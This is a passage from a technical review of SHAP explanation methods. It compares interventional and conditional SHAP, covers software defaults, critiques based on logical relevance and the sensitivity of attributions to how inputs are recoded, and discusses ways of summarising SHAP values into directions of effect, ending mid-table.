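*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested this problem on 10,000 generated rows with 20 inputs. In 99% of the rows, all the inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A model detected these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier would give the five largest attributions to the first five inputs. Interventional SHAP failed to do this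 in a quarter of the explanations when there was very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

This happens because mixing values from two normal rows often produces a row that looks like an outlier, so the calculation itself creates the anomaly it is meant to explain. Outlier detectors are an especially hard case for interventional SHAP because they are designed to react to broken correlations. The test also concerned the ranking of attributions, not their signs.

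### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", which have become the usual terms in this dispute. They argue that the right choice depends on the application.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum make the main argument for the interventional form in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They distinguish a property of a person from the number entered into the algorithm. A person's income and debt may influence each other, but entering a different debt does not change the income field. To learn how the debt field affects the output, one should therefore set its value and draw the other fields from their usual distribution, without conditioning on that value. In their view, what Lundberg and Lee called an approximation is the right definition, and trying to improve on it by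 modelling the correlations is a mistake.

Frye and colleagues reply that a model has no meaningful behaviour where it had no training data. They call computing values from such outputs a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". Rozenfeld accepts that this happens but considers it a practical fault, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, that analysts can at least partly fix. The monotone constraints described above are one such fix for errors in sign.

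The argument for conditional SHAP is that it describes what each input reveals about the outcome. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional SHAP values come to depend only on how well the inputs predict the outcome. They tested this with a model that uses people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they have taken LSD. They also trained 1,024 models, one for each combination of the ten drugs, and measured how much accuracy each drug added. These measurements agreed with the original model's conditional SHAP values, averaged over the data, but not with its interventional ones.

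Rozenfeld objects that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. With two inputs, the conditional value is the average of the value if the first input caused the second and the value if the second caused the first. For the applicant above, these are −1.1 if debt drives income and +0.1 if income drives debt, which average to −0.5. This is a good reason not to read −0.5 as an effect of debt, but it doesn't refute the more modest reading that learning the applicant's debt lowers the risk one should expect the model to predict.

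The experiments on both sides are less decisive than they look. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loan data, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they used interventional SHAP values for the ranking. But in a linear model, setting an input to its average lowers the output by exactly its interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking could have lowered it faster. Janzing and colleagues likewise tested both methods on linear models and scored them by their distance from b(x − average), which is the formula for the interventional SHAP value in a linear model.

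In a second test, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it helped that conditional SHAP spreads credit across the group. When they used an Elastic Net, which keeps more of the correlated inputs, interventional SHAP spread the credit too. An analyst can therefore get some of the benefit of conditional SHAP by choosing a different model.

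Another example from Frye and colleagues shows that whether interventional SHAP misleads depends on the question. They fitted a decision tree to artificial data whose variables can be read as disease severity, treatment intensity and death. Sicker patients get more treatment, so treated patients die more often, but at any given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. Frye and colleagues wanted to know how much each input adds to the model's accuracy. Interventional SHAP gave treatment a negative share, which is misleading because knowing the treatment does help to predict deaths. But if the question is which way the model responds to treatment, interventional SHAP gives the correct sign. A treated patient's interventional value is negative, while the conditional value is positive if treatment and severity are correlated closely enough.

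### What the software computes

*The Kernel SHAP Method*, a guide to the R package shapr, warns that KernelSHAP may give "a completely wrong answer" when inputs are highly dependent. KernelSHAP is interventional by default, whereas the guide takes the conditional value as the target, which is what shapr estimates.

Users can switch between the two forms of TreeSHAP without noticing. According to its documentation, SHAP's tree explainer has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47. This setting computes interventional SHAP if the user supplies background data and a "path-dependent" version otherwise. In another package, shapiq, the tree explainer is path-dependent unless the user changes the mode.

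The path-dependent version sends a row down each tree. At a split on a known input, it follows the branch that matches the row's value. At a split on an absent input, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Those shares reflect only the splits higher up in the tree, so the method accounts for only some correlations.

The result can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose a lender has 100 customers. Forty have high debt and high income, 40 have low debt and low income, 10 have high debt and low income, and 10 have low debt and high income. Among customers with low debt, the predicted risk is 10% for high earners and 30% for low earners. High debt adds 2 percentage points in both income groups. The average prediction is 21%. A customer with high debt and high income has a predicted risk of 12% and gets the following SHAP values.

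| Method | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +1.0 | −10.0 |
| Conditional | −2.3 | −6.7 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on income first | +0.7 | −9.7 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on debt first | −2.0 | −7.0 |

The two trees make identical predictions, but their path-dependent SHAP values for debt have opposite signs. If the tree splits on debt first, the customer goes down a branch where 80% of people have high incomes, and the method attributes the low average risk there to debt. If the tree splits on income first, the method gives each income group half the weight, as interventional SHAP does.

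Fitting algorithms tend to split first on the most predictive input, which here is income. That may be why Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent values in the LSD model roughly tracked the interventional ones, although they were larger for the most predictive drug. Kumar and colleagues note that the path-dependent method can't credit an input that none of the trees use. An analyst who wants the model's direction should therefore supply background data and explicitly set the option to "interventional".

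### Attempts to combine the two

Several recent methods try to avoid impossible rows without modelling every correlation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) uses only model outputs from the region where data occur. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses the rules of the database behind the table. For example, if each age belongs to exactly one life stage, fixing an applicant's age at 35 also fixes the life stage at "middle".

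In one example, KernelSHAP ranked life stage as the most important input to a 35-year-old applicant's result, with a value of +0.23. Some of the rows used to calculate that value combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older". With RelShap, the value for life stage fell to exactly zero and age ranked first.

Lee and colleagues also tested a model whose output depended only on age for all possible rows but included an arbitrary extra term for impossible ones. KernelSHAP broke the rule linking age and life stage 31.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% for conditional SHAP, 5.1% for Taufiq and colleagues' method, and 0% for RelShap. Only RelShap always gave age the larger attribution. However, the test compared absolute values, so it didn't check whether the signs were right.

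RelShap can still give an input a value with the wrong sign. Suppose a score starts at 10, rises by 1 point for every 10 years of age, and is 10 points lower for people in the life stage "older". The background has two people, a 30-year-old in the stage "middle" with a score of 13 and a 60-year-old in the stage "older" with a score of 6. For the 60-year-old, interventional SHAP gives +1.5 for age and −5 for life stage. Under RelShap's rule, each input determines the other, so whichever is added first gets the whole drop from the average of 9.5 to 6. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets −1.75, so the value for age is negative even though the score rises with age within each life stage. RelShap removes the impossible rows but, like conditional SHAP, credits an input with the effects of whatever it determines.

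*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) reports both answers separately by splitting each step of conditional SHAP into two parts. The first is the change in the average output when input i takes the row's value and the other absent inputs keep their previous distribution. The second is the further change when that distribution is updated to reflect input i's value. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) had used a similar split into direct and indirect effects, but that split requires knowing which inputs cause which.

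For the applicant with high debt and high income, the conditional value of −0.5 splits into +0.3 from debt itself and −0.8 from the information debt carries about income. The trend of −0.3 splits the same way, into +0.5 from the model's slope and −0.8 from the information about income. For an input that the model doesn't use, the first part is always zero.

The first part also satisfies demand monotonicity in any monotone model. The proof for interventional SHAP applies here because raising xᵢ doesn't affect the values drawn for the other absent inputs.

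Michiels and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that predicts forest fires in Algeria. The table shows the rank correlation between each input and the two parts of its SHAP value.

| Input | Direct part | Part through other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.88 | +0.75 |
| Temperature | +0.79 | −0.52 |
| Wind speed | +0.86 | +0.41 |
| Relative humidity | −0.69 | −0.29 |

For rain and temperature, the two parts have opposite directions. The direct part matches common sense, since the predicted risk falls with rain and rises with heat. An ordinary conditional SHAP value would combine it with the opposing part. To separate them, Michiels and colleagues had to estimate how the inputs depend on each other, and they assumed a particular form of distribution to do so. The direct part can still involve unrealistic rows, because the other absent inputs don't adjust to xᵢ.

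## When the size of an attribution misleads

A SHAP value can mislead even when the inputs are independent and the software computes every value exactly. An input can get a value of zero even though changing it would change the prediction, and an input that has no effect on the prediction can get the largest value. This matters for direction because zero has no sign, and because beeswarm plots sort inputs by size, so readers may never look at the ones near the bottom.

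### Contributions that cancel

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example. Their model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row to explain is (1, 1), and the background consists of all four combinations with equal weight. The average output is 3/4 when neither input is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 5/4 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. Adding x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if it joins first and lowers the average by 1/4 if it joins second. Each order has a weight of 1/2, so the SHAP value of x₁ is zero. Adding x₂ raises the average by 1/2 if it joins first and doesn't change it if it joins second, so the SHAP value of x₂ is 1/4.

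Yet changing x₁ from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3/2, while changing x₂ to 0 leaves it at 1. Anyone who used the SHAP values to decide which input to change would pick the wrong one.

The contributions can cancel because the model is not monotone in x₁. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 3/2 to the output when x₂ is 0 and subtracts 1/2 when x₂ is 1. If a model is monotone in a two-valued input, every step in the Shapley calculation has the same sign, so the sum can be zero only if every step is. One of those steps compares the actual row with the same row after the input is switched. With p inputs, that step has a weight of 1/p, which gives a lower bound:

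|φᵢ| ≥ (1/p) × (share of background rows with the other value) × (change in output when the input is switched)

A small SHAP value therefore limits the model's response in this case, but only loosely. With 23 inputs and half the background at the other value, the output can still change by up to 0.46 when the SHAP value is 0.01.

### Relevant and irrelevant inputs

Létoffé and colleagues use logic to judge an input's importance. They call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing those inputs at the row's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any input from it would remove the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the example, x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. They call SHAP values misleading if a relevant input gets a value of zero or an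 irrelevant input gets a nonzero value.

The first counterexamples were Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that both kinds of failure can occur in the same row. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that for any number of inputs that is four or more, some Boolean function has a row in which an irrelevant input gets the largest absolute Shapley value.

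Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs to find out how common such cases are. Each function's truth table has 16 rows.

| Finding | Functions with at least one such row | Share of all rows |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
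| A relevant input has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest value | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The share of rows better reflects what a user would encounter, because one bad row out of 16 is enough to put a function in the middle column. Even so, most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that no one would fit to data.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging fruit ripeness. At least one irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 19.7% of the possible rows of the first tree and 16.8% of the second. In models they built from five public datasets, this happened in 11.5% to 33.3% of the rows tested. These figures include every row where an irrelevant input ranked higher, however small the gap.

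### Monotone counterexamples

Monotonicity doesn't prevent an irrelevant input from ranking first. The main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* is monotone in only one of its four inputs, but the full count includes functions that are monotone in every input. Suppose a lender flags an account if it has a large balance and at least one of three warning signs. One account has a large balance and no warning signs, so the output is 0. The background again contains every combination equally often.

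Learning that the balance is large raises the average output by 7/16 if none of the warning signs is known yet, by 3/8 if one is already known to be absent, and by 1/4 if two are. It does not change the average output if all three are known to be absent. These four cases are equally likely, so the SHAP value of the balance is the average of the four effects, 17/64, or about 0.27. Each absent warning sign gets −15/64, or about −0.23. This ranking conflicts with relevance, because the balance comes first although the absence of warning signs is enough to keep the account unflagged at any balance. The SHAP values all have the correct sign, as the guarantee for monotone models requires.

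Huang and Marques-Silva extended the argument to models with more than two classes, but one of their main examples is less convincing. The model predicts class 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and otherwise predicts class 0, 2 or 3, depending on x₂ and x₃. At the row (1, 0, 0), x₁ alone guarantees the prediction, yet the SHAP values are −0.04 for x₁, −0.17 for x₂ and −0.29 for x₃. SHAP computes these values by averaging the class labels as if class 3 were three times class 1. If the analyst instead explains whether the model predicts class 1, the output equals x₁, and SHAP gives 0.5 to x₁ and zero to the others.

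Regression models avoid this objection because their outputs are real quantities. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) also covers models that are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output can't change faster than some fixed rate as the inputs change. One such model has two inputs between 0 and 2, spread evenly:

| | x₁ ≤ 1 | x₁ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ | 2x₁ − 1 |
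| x₂ ≥ 1 | 7x₁x₂ − 6x₁ − 7x₂ + 7 | −x₁x₂ + 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 |

At the row (1, 1), the four average outputs are the same as in the first example, so the SHAP values are again 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. But this model is monotone in both inputs. The value for x₁ is zero even though the model's slope in x₁ is at least 1 everywhere, and the value for x₂ is positive even though raising x₂ never raises the output. The sign guarantee doesn't apply because both input values lie in the middle of the background.

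The SHAP trend helps explain the zero. With x₂ held at 1, the SHAP value of x₁ rises from −1.875 at x₁ = 0 to +1.875 at x₁ = 2, passing through zero at x₁ = 1. Similarly, in a linear model, savings have a SHAP value of zero for an applicant whose savings are exactly average.

The trend in the SHAP value of x₂ is also misleading. With x₁ held at 1, the output is 1 at every value of x₂, yet the SHAP value of x₂ falls from 0.25 to −0.75 as x₂ goes from 1 to 2. It falls because the Shapley calculation also includes other values of x₁, where the same increase in x₂ lowers the output.

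### Average contribution and logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the reply that SHAP and logical relevance are different measures, so a disagreement between them doesn't refute either one. A SHAP value is an average contribution relative to the background, and an input can contribute on average without being needed for a particular prediction.

Their own disease tree supports this reply. In that tree, petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) guarantee a positive diagnosis, but one patient without them gets a positive diagnosis because of other inputs. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant by the logical definition, but its SHAP value is −0.143, larger in magnitude than the 0.045 of two relevant inputs. A doctor would probably agree that the absence counts against the disease, even though it didn't change the diagnosis here.

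Marques-Silva and Huang answer that researchers promised more than this when they promoted Shapley values. They quote Strumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in an early paper on the method that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva add that a minimal set of changes that alters a prediction never includes a change to an irrelevant input. Someone looking for the smallest change that would reverse a decision can therefore ignore irrelevant inputs, whatever their SHAP values are.

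The reply rebuts the charge in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed", but it doesn't help a reader who takes the size of a SHAP value as the size of the model's response. The first example shows this without any theory of relevance, because changing the input with a SHAP value of zero moves the output by half a point, while changing the other input doesn't move it at all.

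Relevance doesn't measure the model's response either. Changing an irrelevant input alone can't change the prediction, but the same can be true of a relevant one. Another patient in the disease tree has petechiae, so changing any other input leaves the diagnosis positive. The patient's area of residence still counts as relevant, because it also belongs to a minimal sufficient set with age, seizures and headache. Huang and Marques-Silva present the SHAP value of zero for area of residence as a failure, but zero correctly describes the effect of changing that input alone.

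### Scores built on sufficiency

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function for these problems, not the Shapley formula. Among the replacements they have developed is a value function that no longer averages the model's output:

v(S) = 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The Shapley formula then divides a total of 1 among the inputs, and an input gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the first example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the lender's flagging rule, each of the three absent warning signs gets 1/3 and the balance gets 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops related scores, including some based on the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that weights all sets equally.

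These scores can't show the direction of an input's effect. Adding an input to a sufficient set never makes the set insufficient, so every score is zero or positive. An input that raised the prediction can get the same score as one that lowered it.

Scores based on which inputs guarantee the output discard most information about size. Suppose the model is 100x₁ + 0.001x₂, each input is 0 or 1, and the row is (1, 1). Both inputs must be fixed to guarantee the exact output, so each gets a score of 1/2. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues let the user set a tolerance below which a change doesn't count. With a tolerance of 1, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, so the scores can depend on the user's choice of tolerance.

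Checking sufficiency is hard for complex models. *The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced a tool called nuSHAP that can check it on a sample of rows instead, such as the training table. In this check, a set of inputs counts as sufficient if no sampled row with the same values for those inputs has a different prediction. If nobody else in the table has exactly the applicant's income, income alone passes this check.

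In their 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets, with 50 rows from each, and on 20 images of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap between the tools' top five inputs from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the first few places. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data, about 0.2 or less on several larger datasets, and 0 on the digits. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools is too strong for the iris data, although some overlap is inevitable there because the data has only four inputs. The low scores elsewhere show that the two tools measure different things, but not which one better predicts what happens when an input changes.

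*The Explanation Game* argues that users should stop using existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most. nuSHAP is not a substitute for them if the user needs to know the direction of an effect.

### Recoding an input

The size of a SHAP value also depends on how the analyst codes the input. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied two common data preparation steps, grouping ages into bins and merging racial categories. Their boosted-tree models used 2018 survey data from Virginia to predict whether 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance.

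For one person in the income data, age ranked as the most important input, with a SHAP value of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues divided age into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of their bin. Age's SHAP value fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place, although the model was the same.

For example, suppose the score in a lender's linear model rises by 0.1 points per year of age, and the average applicant is 45. The analyst groups ages into two bins, under 50 with a median of 40, and 50 or over with a median of 55. Two-thirds of applicants are in the younger bin, so the average age after binning is still 45.

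| Applicant's age | SHAP value with exact ages | SHAP value with binned ages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 48 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Binning shrinks the first applicant's value by two-thirds and reverses the sign of the second's, but the model's score still rises by 0.1 points per year for both. The binned values actually explain the prediction for a 40-year-old, and by completeness they add up to that person's score minus the average score.

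Hwang and colleagues tracked the sizes and ranks of attributions but not their signs. They also measured fidelity, the share of altered explanations that still matched the original decision. In one test, an attack used a search algorithm to choose the bin edges that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal-width bins. Fidelity on the income data was 88.6% with two bins, so more than one explanation in ten did not match the original decision, and 94.6% with seven bins.

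Merging racial categories was harder to detect, with fidelity staying at 98% or above. In the health-insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

In a separate set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on the recoded data each time. The rank of age then changed by as much as 20 places for some people. A shift that large is possible with only eight original inputs because each category of a categorical input had its own column. When age had been the most important input, it often fell by three to five places. These changes are not necessarily errors, because a model trained on two age bins can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 49-year-old, and age may really matter less to it.

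With a fixed model, the lower value does not show how the model uses age. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this to hide its use of a protected characteristic from an auditor who receives only the prepared data. They recommend that audits also cover how the company prepared the data. An auditor who has the original rows can add the SHAP values to the background average and compare the total with the model's prediction for the original row. A mismatch can reveal the recoding even when the final decision is the same.

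## Reducing many SHAP values to one direction

For a model with 20 inputs, there are 100,000 SHAP values for 5,000 patients. Published studies usually reduce these to one direction per input, often shown as a plus or minus sign in a table. They may take the direction from the average SHAP value, from the correlation between the input and its SHAP values, or from a regression of the model's output on the inputs.

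The choice of summary matters because two summaries can give opposite signs for the same model. Petit, Vuillerme and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine use among physicians in the German outpatient sector*, used a boosted-tree model with 53 inputs to predict which of 165 physicians used telemedicine. They compared the direction of each input's SHAP trend with the sign of its mean SHAP value, which they describe as the conventional method. The two agreed for only 17 of the 53 inputs, and for 13 of the 20 most important ones. For the other seven, plots of SHAP values against the input supported the trend. The model was barely better than chance (AUC 0.53), so neither set of signs is good evidence about physicians, but the comparison still shows how much two summaries of one model can differ.

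### Why the mean signed SHAP value fails

It seems natural that an input which raises predictions should have a positive mean SHAP value. But every SHAP value is already a comparison with the background, and the differences largely cancel when averaged. In a linear model, where each value is the coefficient times the input's distance from its background average, the mean is

mean φᵢ = wᵢ × (mean of xᵢ in the evaluated rows − mean of xᵢ in the background)

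Suppose a lender's model raises the score by 2 points per $1,000 of savings, and the background applicants average $7,000 in savings. The mean SHAP value of savings is then −3 for a group that averages $5,500 and +2 for a group that averages $8,000, even though the model is the same and more savings always raise the score.

Under interventional SHAP, an input's mean SHAP value is exactly zero for any model if the evaluated rows are also the background rows. With a single baseline, swapping the row and the baseline reverses the sign of every attribution. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) calls this the additive inverse property. When every row takes both roles, each pair of rows contributes two attributions that cancel. For example, rows A and B of the lender's model have SHAP values of −4 and 4 for missed payments.

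In practice the two sets of rows usually differ a little, so the mean is a small number whose sign depends on the sample. Park, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this instability in *Five‐Year Changes in Nurses’ Compassion Competence and Associated Factors*. They fitted three kinds of tree model to data on 332 Korean nurses to predict how a questionnaire score for compassionate care changed over five years. Ignoring sign, the mean SHAP values of all the inputs added up to only 3.1–4.5% of the total of the mean absolute SHAP values. They then refitted each kind of model 500 times on about 80% of the nurses. For four leading inputs, the sign of the mean SHAP value matched the full-sample sign in only 39–71% of refits, while the sign of the rank correlation between the input and its SHAP values matched in 97–100%.

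The rank correlation described the models consistently across refits, but this doesn't mean the models were accurate. The refits shared much of their data, and all three kinds of model predicted the held-out nurses worse than using the average would have.

The problem is worse when the evaluated rows come from a different population. In *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer’s disease classifiers*, Chakravarthy (2026) trained models on gut bacteria from three groups of participants, used those groups as the SHAP background, and tested the models on a fourth group. Group membership accounted for 17.2% of the variation in bacterial composition, and diagnosis for 1.4%. A positive mean SHAP value could therefore indicate that more of a bacterium raised the predicted risk, or that the bacterium lowered the risk and was scarcer in the test group. Chakravarthy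 rejected the measure for this reason.

Within a single group, Chakravarthy explained each tenth of the data with the other nine tenths as background, so that the mean SHAP value would not be forced to zero. This helps less than it seems to, because with ten equal parts, the gaps between each part's mean and the mean of the rest add up to zero. If the coefficient were the same in all ten fits, the overall mean SHAP value would still be zero.

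For logistic regression, Chakravarthy used the sign of the coefficient and called it stable if at least 8 of the 10 fits agreed on it. Eight bacterial genera had a stable positive coefficient in one group and a stable negative one in another. Chakravarthy treated this as a description, not a formal test, because the ten fits share most of their rows. For the boosted-tree model, which has no coefficients, Chakravarthy reported no directions. That was cautious, but an analyst could have measured the model's response with finite differences.

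### What the mean absolute value leaves out

Most importance rankings use the mean absolute SHAP value. In a linear model, this is the absolute value of the coefficient times the input's average distance from its background mean. Positive and negative values no longer cancel, but coefficients of +2 and −2 give the same result, so the ranking needs a separate measure of direction.

The mean absolute value can also be near zero for an input that matters only in rare cases. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They trained a small neural network to predict how well a reward model would judge each pair of answers, and used SHAP to explain that network. One input, which recorded whether an answer had broken a moderation policy, was active in only 0.57% of pairs.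 Its mean absolute SHAP value for performance on training pairs rounded to 0.00. Yet its correlation with its SHAP values was +0.99, and in the pairs where it was active, it typically ranked around third among the inputs.

Verhoeven and colleagues therefore reported several numbers for each input, including the mean absolute SHAP value for size, a correlation for direction, and a slope for the expected change in the SHAP value per unit of the input.

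### Rank correlation and the rows it hides

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the input values and the SHAP values with their ranks and measures how closely the two orders match. It is +1 if a higher input always comes with a higher SHAP value, and −1 if a higher input always comes with a lower one. Unlike the mean signed value, it doesn't change when changing the background shifts all the SHAP values by the same amount, as happens in an additive model.

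If an additive model's output rises with an input, the rank correlation between the input's values and its interventional SHAP values is +1, apart from ties. For a near-monotone model, the correlation usually has the sign that matches the input's effect in most rows. With conditional SHAP, the correlation can have the wrong sign even for a linear model, as in the example of debt and income.

The following cases show how much information can be lost when many SHAP values are reduced to a single number. In each case, x is spread evenly over its range, and the evaluated rows also serve as the background. Where some rows respond differently to x than others, a second input, independent of x, determines which rows do.

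| Output | Range of x | Rows where raising x lowers the output | Mean absolute SHAP value | Rank correlation | Slope of output on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1 to 1 | 0% | 0.50 | +1.00 | +1.0 |
| x in 90% of rows, −x in 10% | −1 to 1 | 10% | 0.41 | +0.92 | +0.8 |
| x in half the rows, −x in half | −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | −1 to 3 | 25% | 2.19 | +0.88 | +2.0 |

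A correlation can be near +0.9 even when the effect is reversed in a tenth or a quarter of the rows. It can be higher still if the reversed rows respond less strongly. For example, the rank correlation rises to +0.97 if the output in the 10% group is −0.5x instead of −x. The SHAP trend is then upward in both groups, because the minority's SHAP values partly reflect the majority's response, so even a plot coloured by the second input would show no downward slope.

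A correlation of zero is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the model ignores the input, that the input has opposite effects in two groups, or that the effect is U-shaped. A large mean absolute SHAP value rules out the first explanation but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Park and colleagues labelled correlations between −0.1 and +0.1 as "no consistent direction", which is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean "no effect".

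U-shaped effects occur in practice. Verhoeven and colleagues found that differences in length and complexity between two answers had a fairly linear effect on how well the reward model judged them, but that pairs tended to be easier to judge when the difference in emotion was extreme in either direction. A straight-line correlation would miss this second pattern.

Petit and colleagues had planned to handle such cases by fitting a smooth curve to the SHAP values and averaging its slope. The fitting failed for all 23 inputs on which they tried it, so they used rank correlations instead. An average slope would not have solved the problem anyway, since the average slope of a symmetrical U is zero. For the other 30 inputs, which had only two values, they compared the mean SHAP values of the two groups. This works well in a linear model, where the difference between the two means equals the coefficient,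 however rare one of the values is.

Reporting the share of rows where the prediction rises as an input increases, and the share where it falls, would reveal both kinds of reversal. This requires one finite difference per row and input, or about 100,000 extra predictions for 20 inputs and 5,000 patients, but no SHAP values.

### When two summaries agree

Researchers sometimes check a SHAP direction against a second method. Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, using a random forest that predicted complications within 30 days of a hip or knee replacement. The data covered 517,826 operations, 6.67% of which led to complications, and the model had 20 inputs and an AUC of 0.678. For each input, they compared the overall slope of the partial dependence curve with the rank correlation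 between the input and its SHAP values in 5,000 test patients.

The directions matched for 18 of the 20 inputs. Weighted by importance, the agreement was 97.8%, because the two mismatched inputs were minor. The most important inputs had strong correlations, such as +0.905 for age, +0.838 for the length of the operation, and −0.862 for hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood.

This agreement is good evidence that interactions in the model were not strong enough to reverse the average trend of the main inputs. But both methods average the outputs of the same model, so neither independently confirms the other, and in an additive model they can't disagree. The comparison also didn't involve patient outcomes.

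Some of the directions on which the two methods agreed are in fact hard to believe.

| Input | Partial dependence | Rank correlation with SHAP value | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss above 10% | lower risk | −0.827 | 60.7% |
| More severe diabetes | lower risk | −0.405 | not among the inputs with most gaps |
| Higher haemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar) | lower risk | −0.048 | 90.2% |
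| Elective surgery | lower risk | +0.645 | 60.7% |
| More dependent on others for daily care | lower risk | +0.229 | not among the inputs with most gaps |

Surgeons would expect severe weight loss, diabetes and high blood sugar to raise the risk. Only 314 patients had severe weight loss recorded, and Joachim and colleagues kept "missing" as its own category, so the model may have learned something about which hospitals filled in the form. They replaced missing blood-sugar values with the median, which leaves little information in that input. The blood-sugar correlation of −0.048 still counted as a match.

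SHAP and partial dependence disagree in the last two rows. Partial dependence gives the more plausible direction for elective surgery, and SHAP does for dependence on others, so the disagreements don't favour either method.

An overall direction can also be a poor guide to one patient. One example patient in the study had a 163-minute operation, about two standard deviations longer than average. Despite the correlation of +0.838 across patients, this operation's length had a SHAP value of −0.0011. Joachim and colleagues prefer partial dependence for clinical guidelines, partly because it shows where risk begins to climb, in this case at about 120 minutes. The whole curve shows this, but reducing it to the sign of its slope hides bends and reversals, as a rank correlation does.

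### Regressing the model's output on its inputs

A regression can summarise the model directly and attach a margin of error to each direction. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP only to choose the inputs. It ranks them by mean absolute SHAP value, keeps the top few, and uses those in a linear regression to predict the model's output rather than the real outcome. The resulting table lists each input's importance next to its regression coefficient and confidence interval. It also reports how much the coefficients change when the rows are resampled, and fidelity, the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces.

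Kim and colleagues prove that an input can be important without having any overall direction. One example is the model 2(x₁² − 1) + x₂, with independent, normally distributed inputs that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean absolute SHAP value is 1.94 for x₁ and 0.80 for x₂. The regression coefficient is 1 for x₂ but 0 for x₁, whose U-shaped effect has no overall direction.

They tested the method on artificial data with two linear inputs, a U-shaped one, a pair that mattered only in combination, and several inputs that were redundant, correlated with others or pure noise. In 100 repetitions, the regression always gave the linear inputs the right sign. About 56% of the inputs that SHAP ranked highest had no clear direction. When an input had no direction, the regression wrongly gave it a strong one 7.3% of the time.

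A second experiment used real inputs from seven public datasets with artificial outcomes, and checked the signs of the coefficients. The share of correct signs ranged from 75% on California house prices to 100% on three other datasets. A sign counted as correct if it matched the sign from the same kind of regression fitted to the full sample, so the test measured whether a smaller sample gave the same sign, not whether the sign described the model well. On the power-plant data, 97% of the signs were correct even though the regression accounted for only 7% of the variation in the model's output.

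With the real outcomes, the results varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Selected inputs with a clear direction | Fidelity | Coefficient stability (1 = unchanged) |
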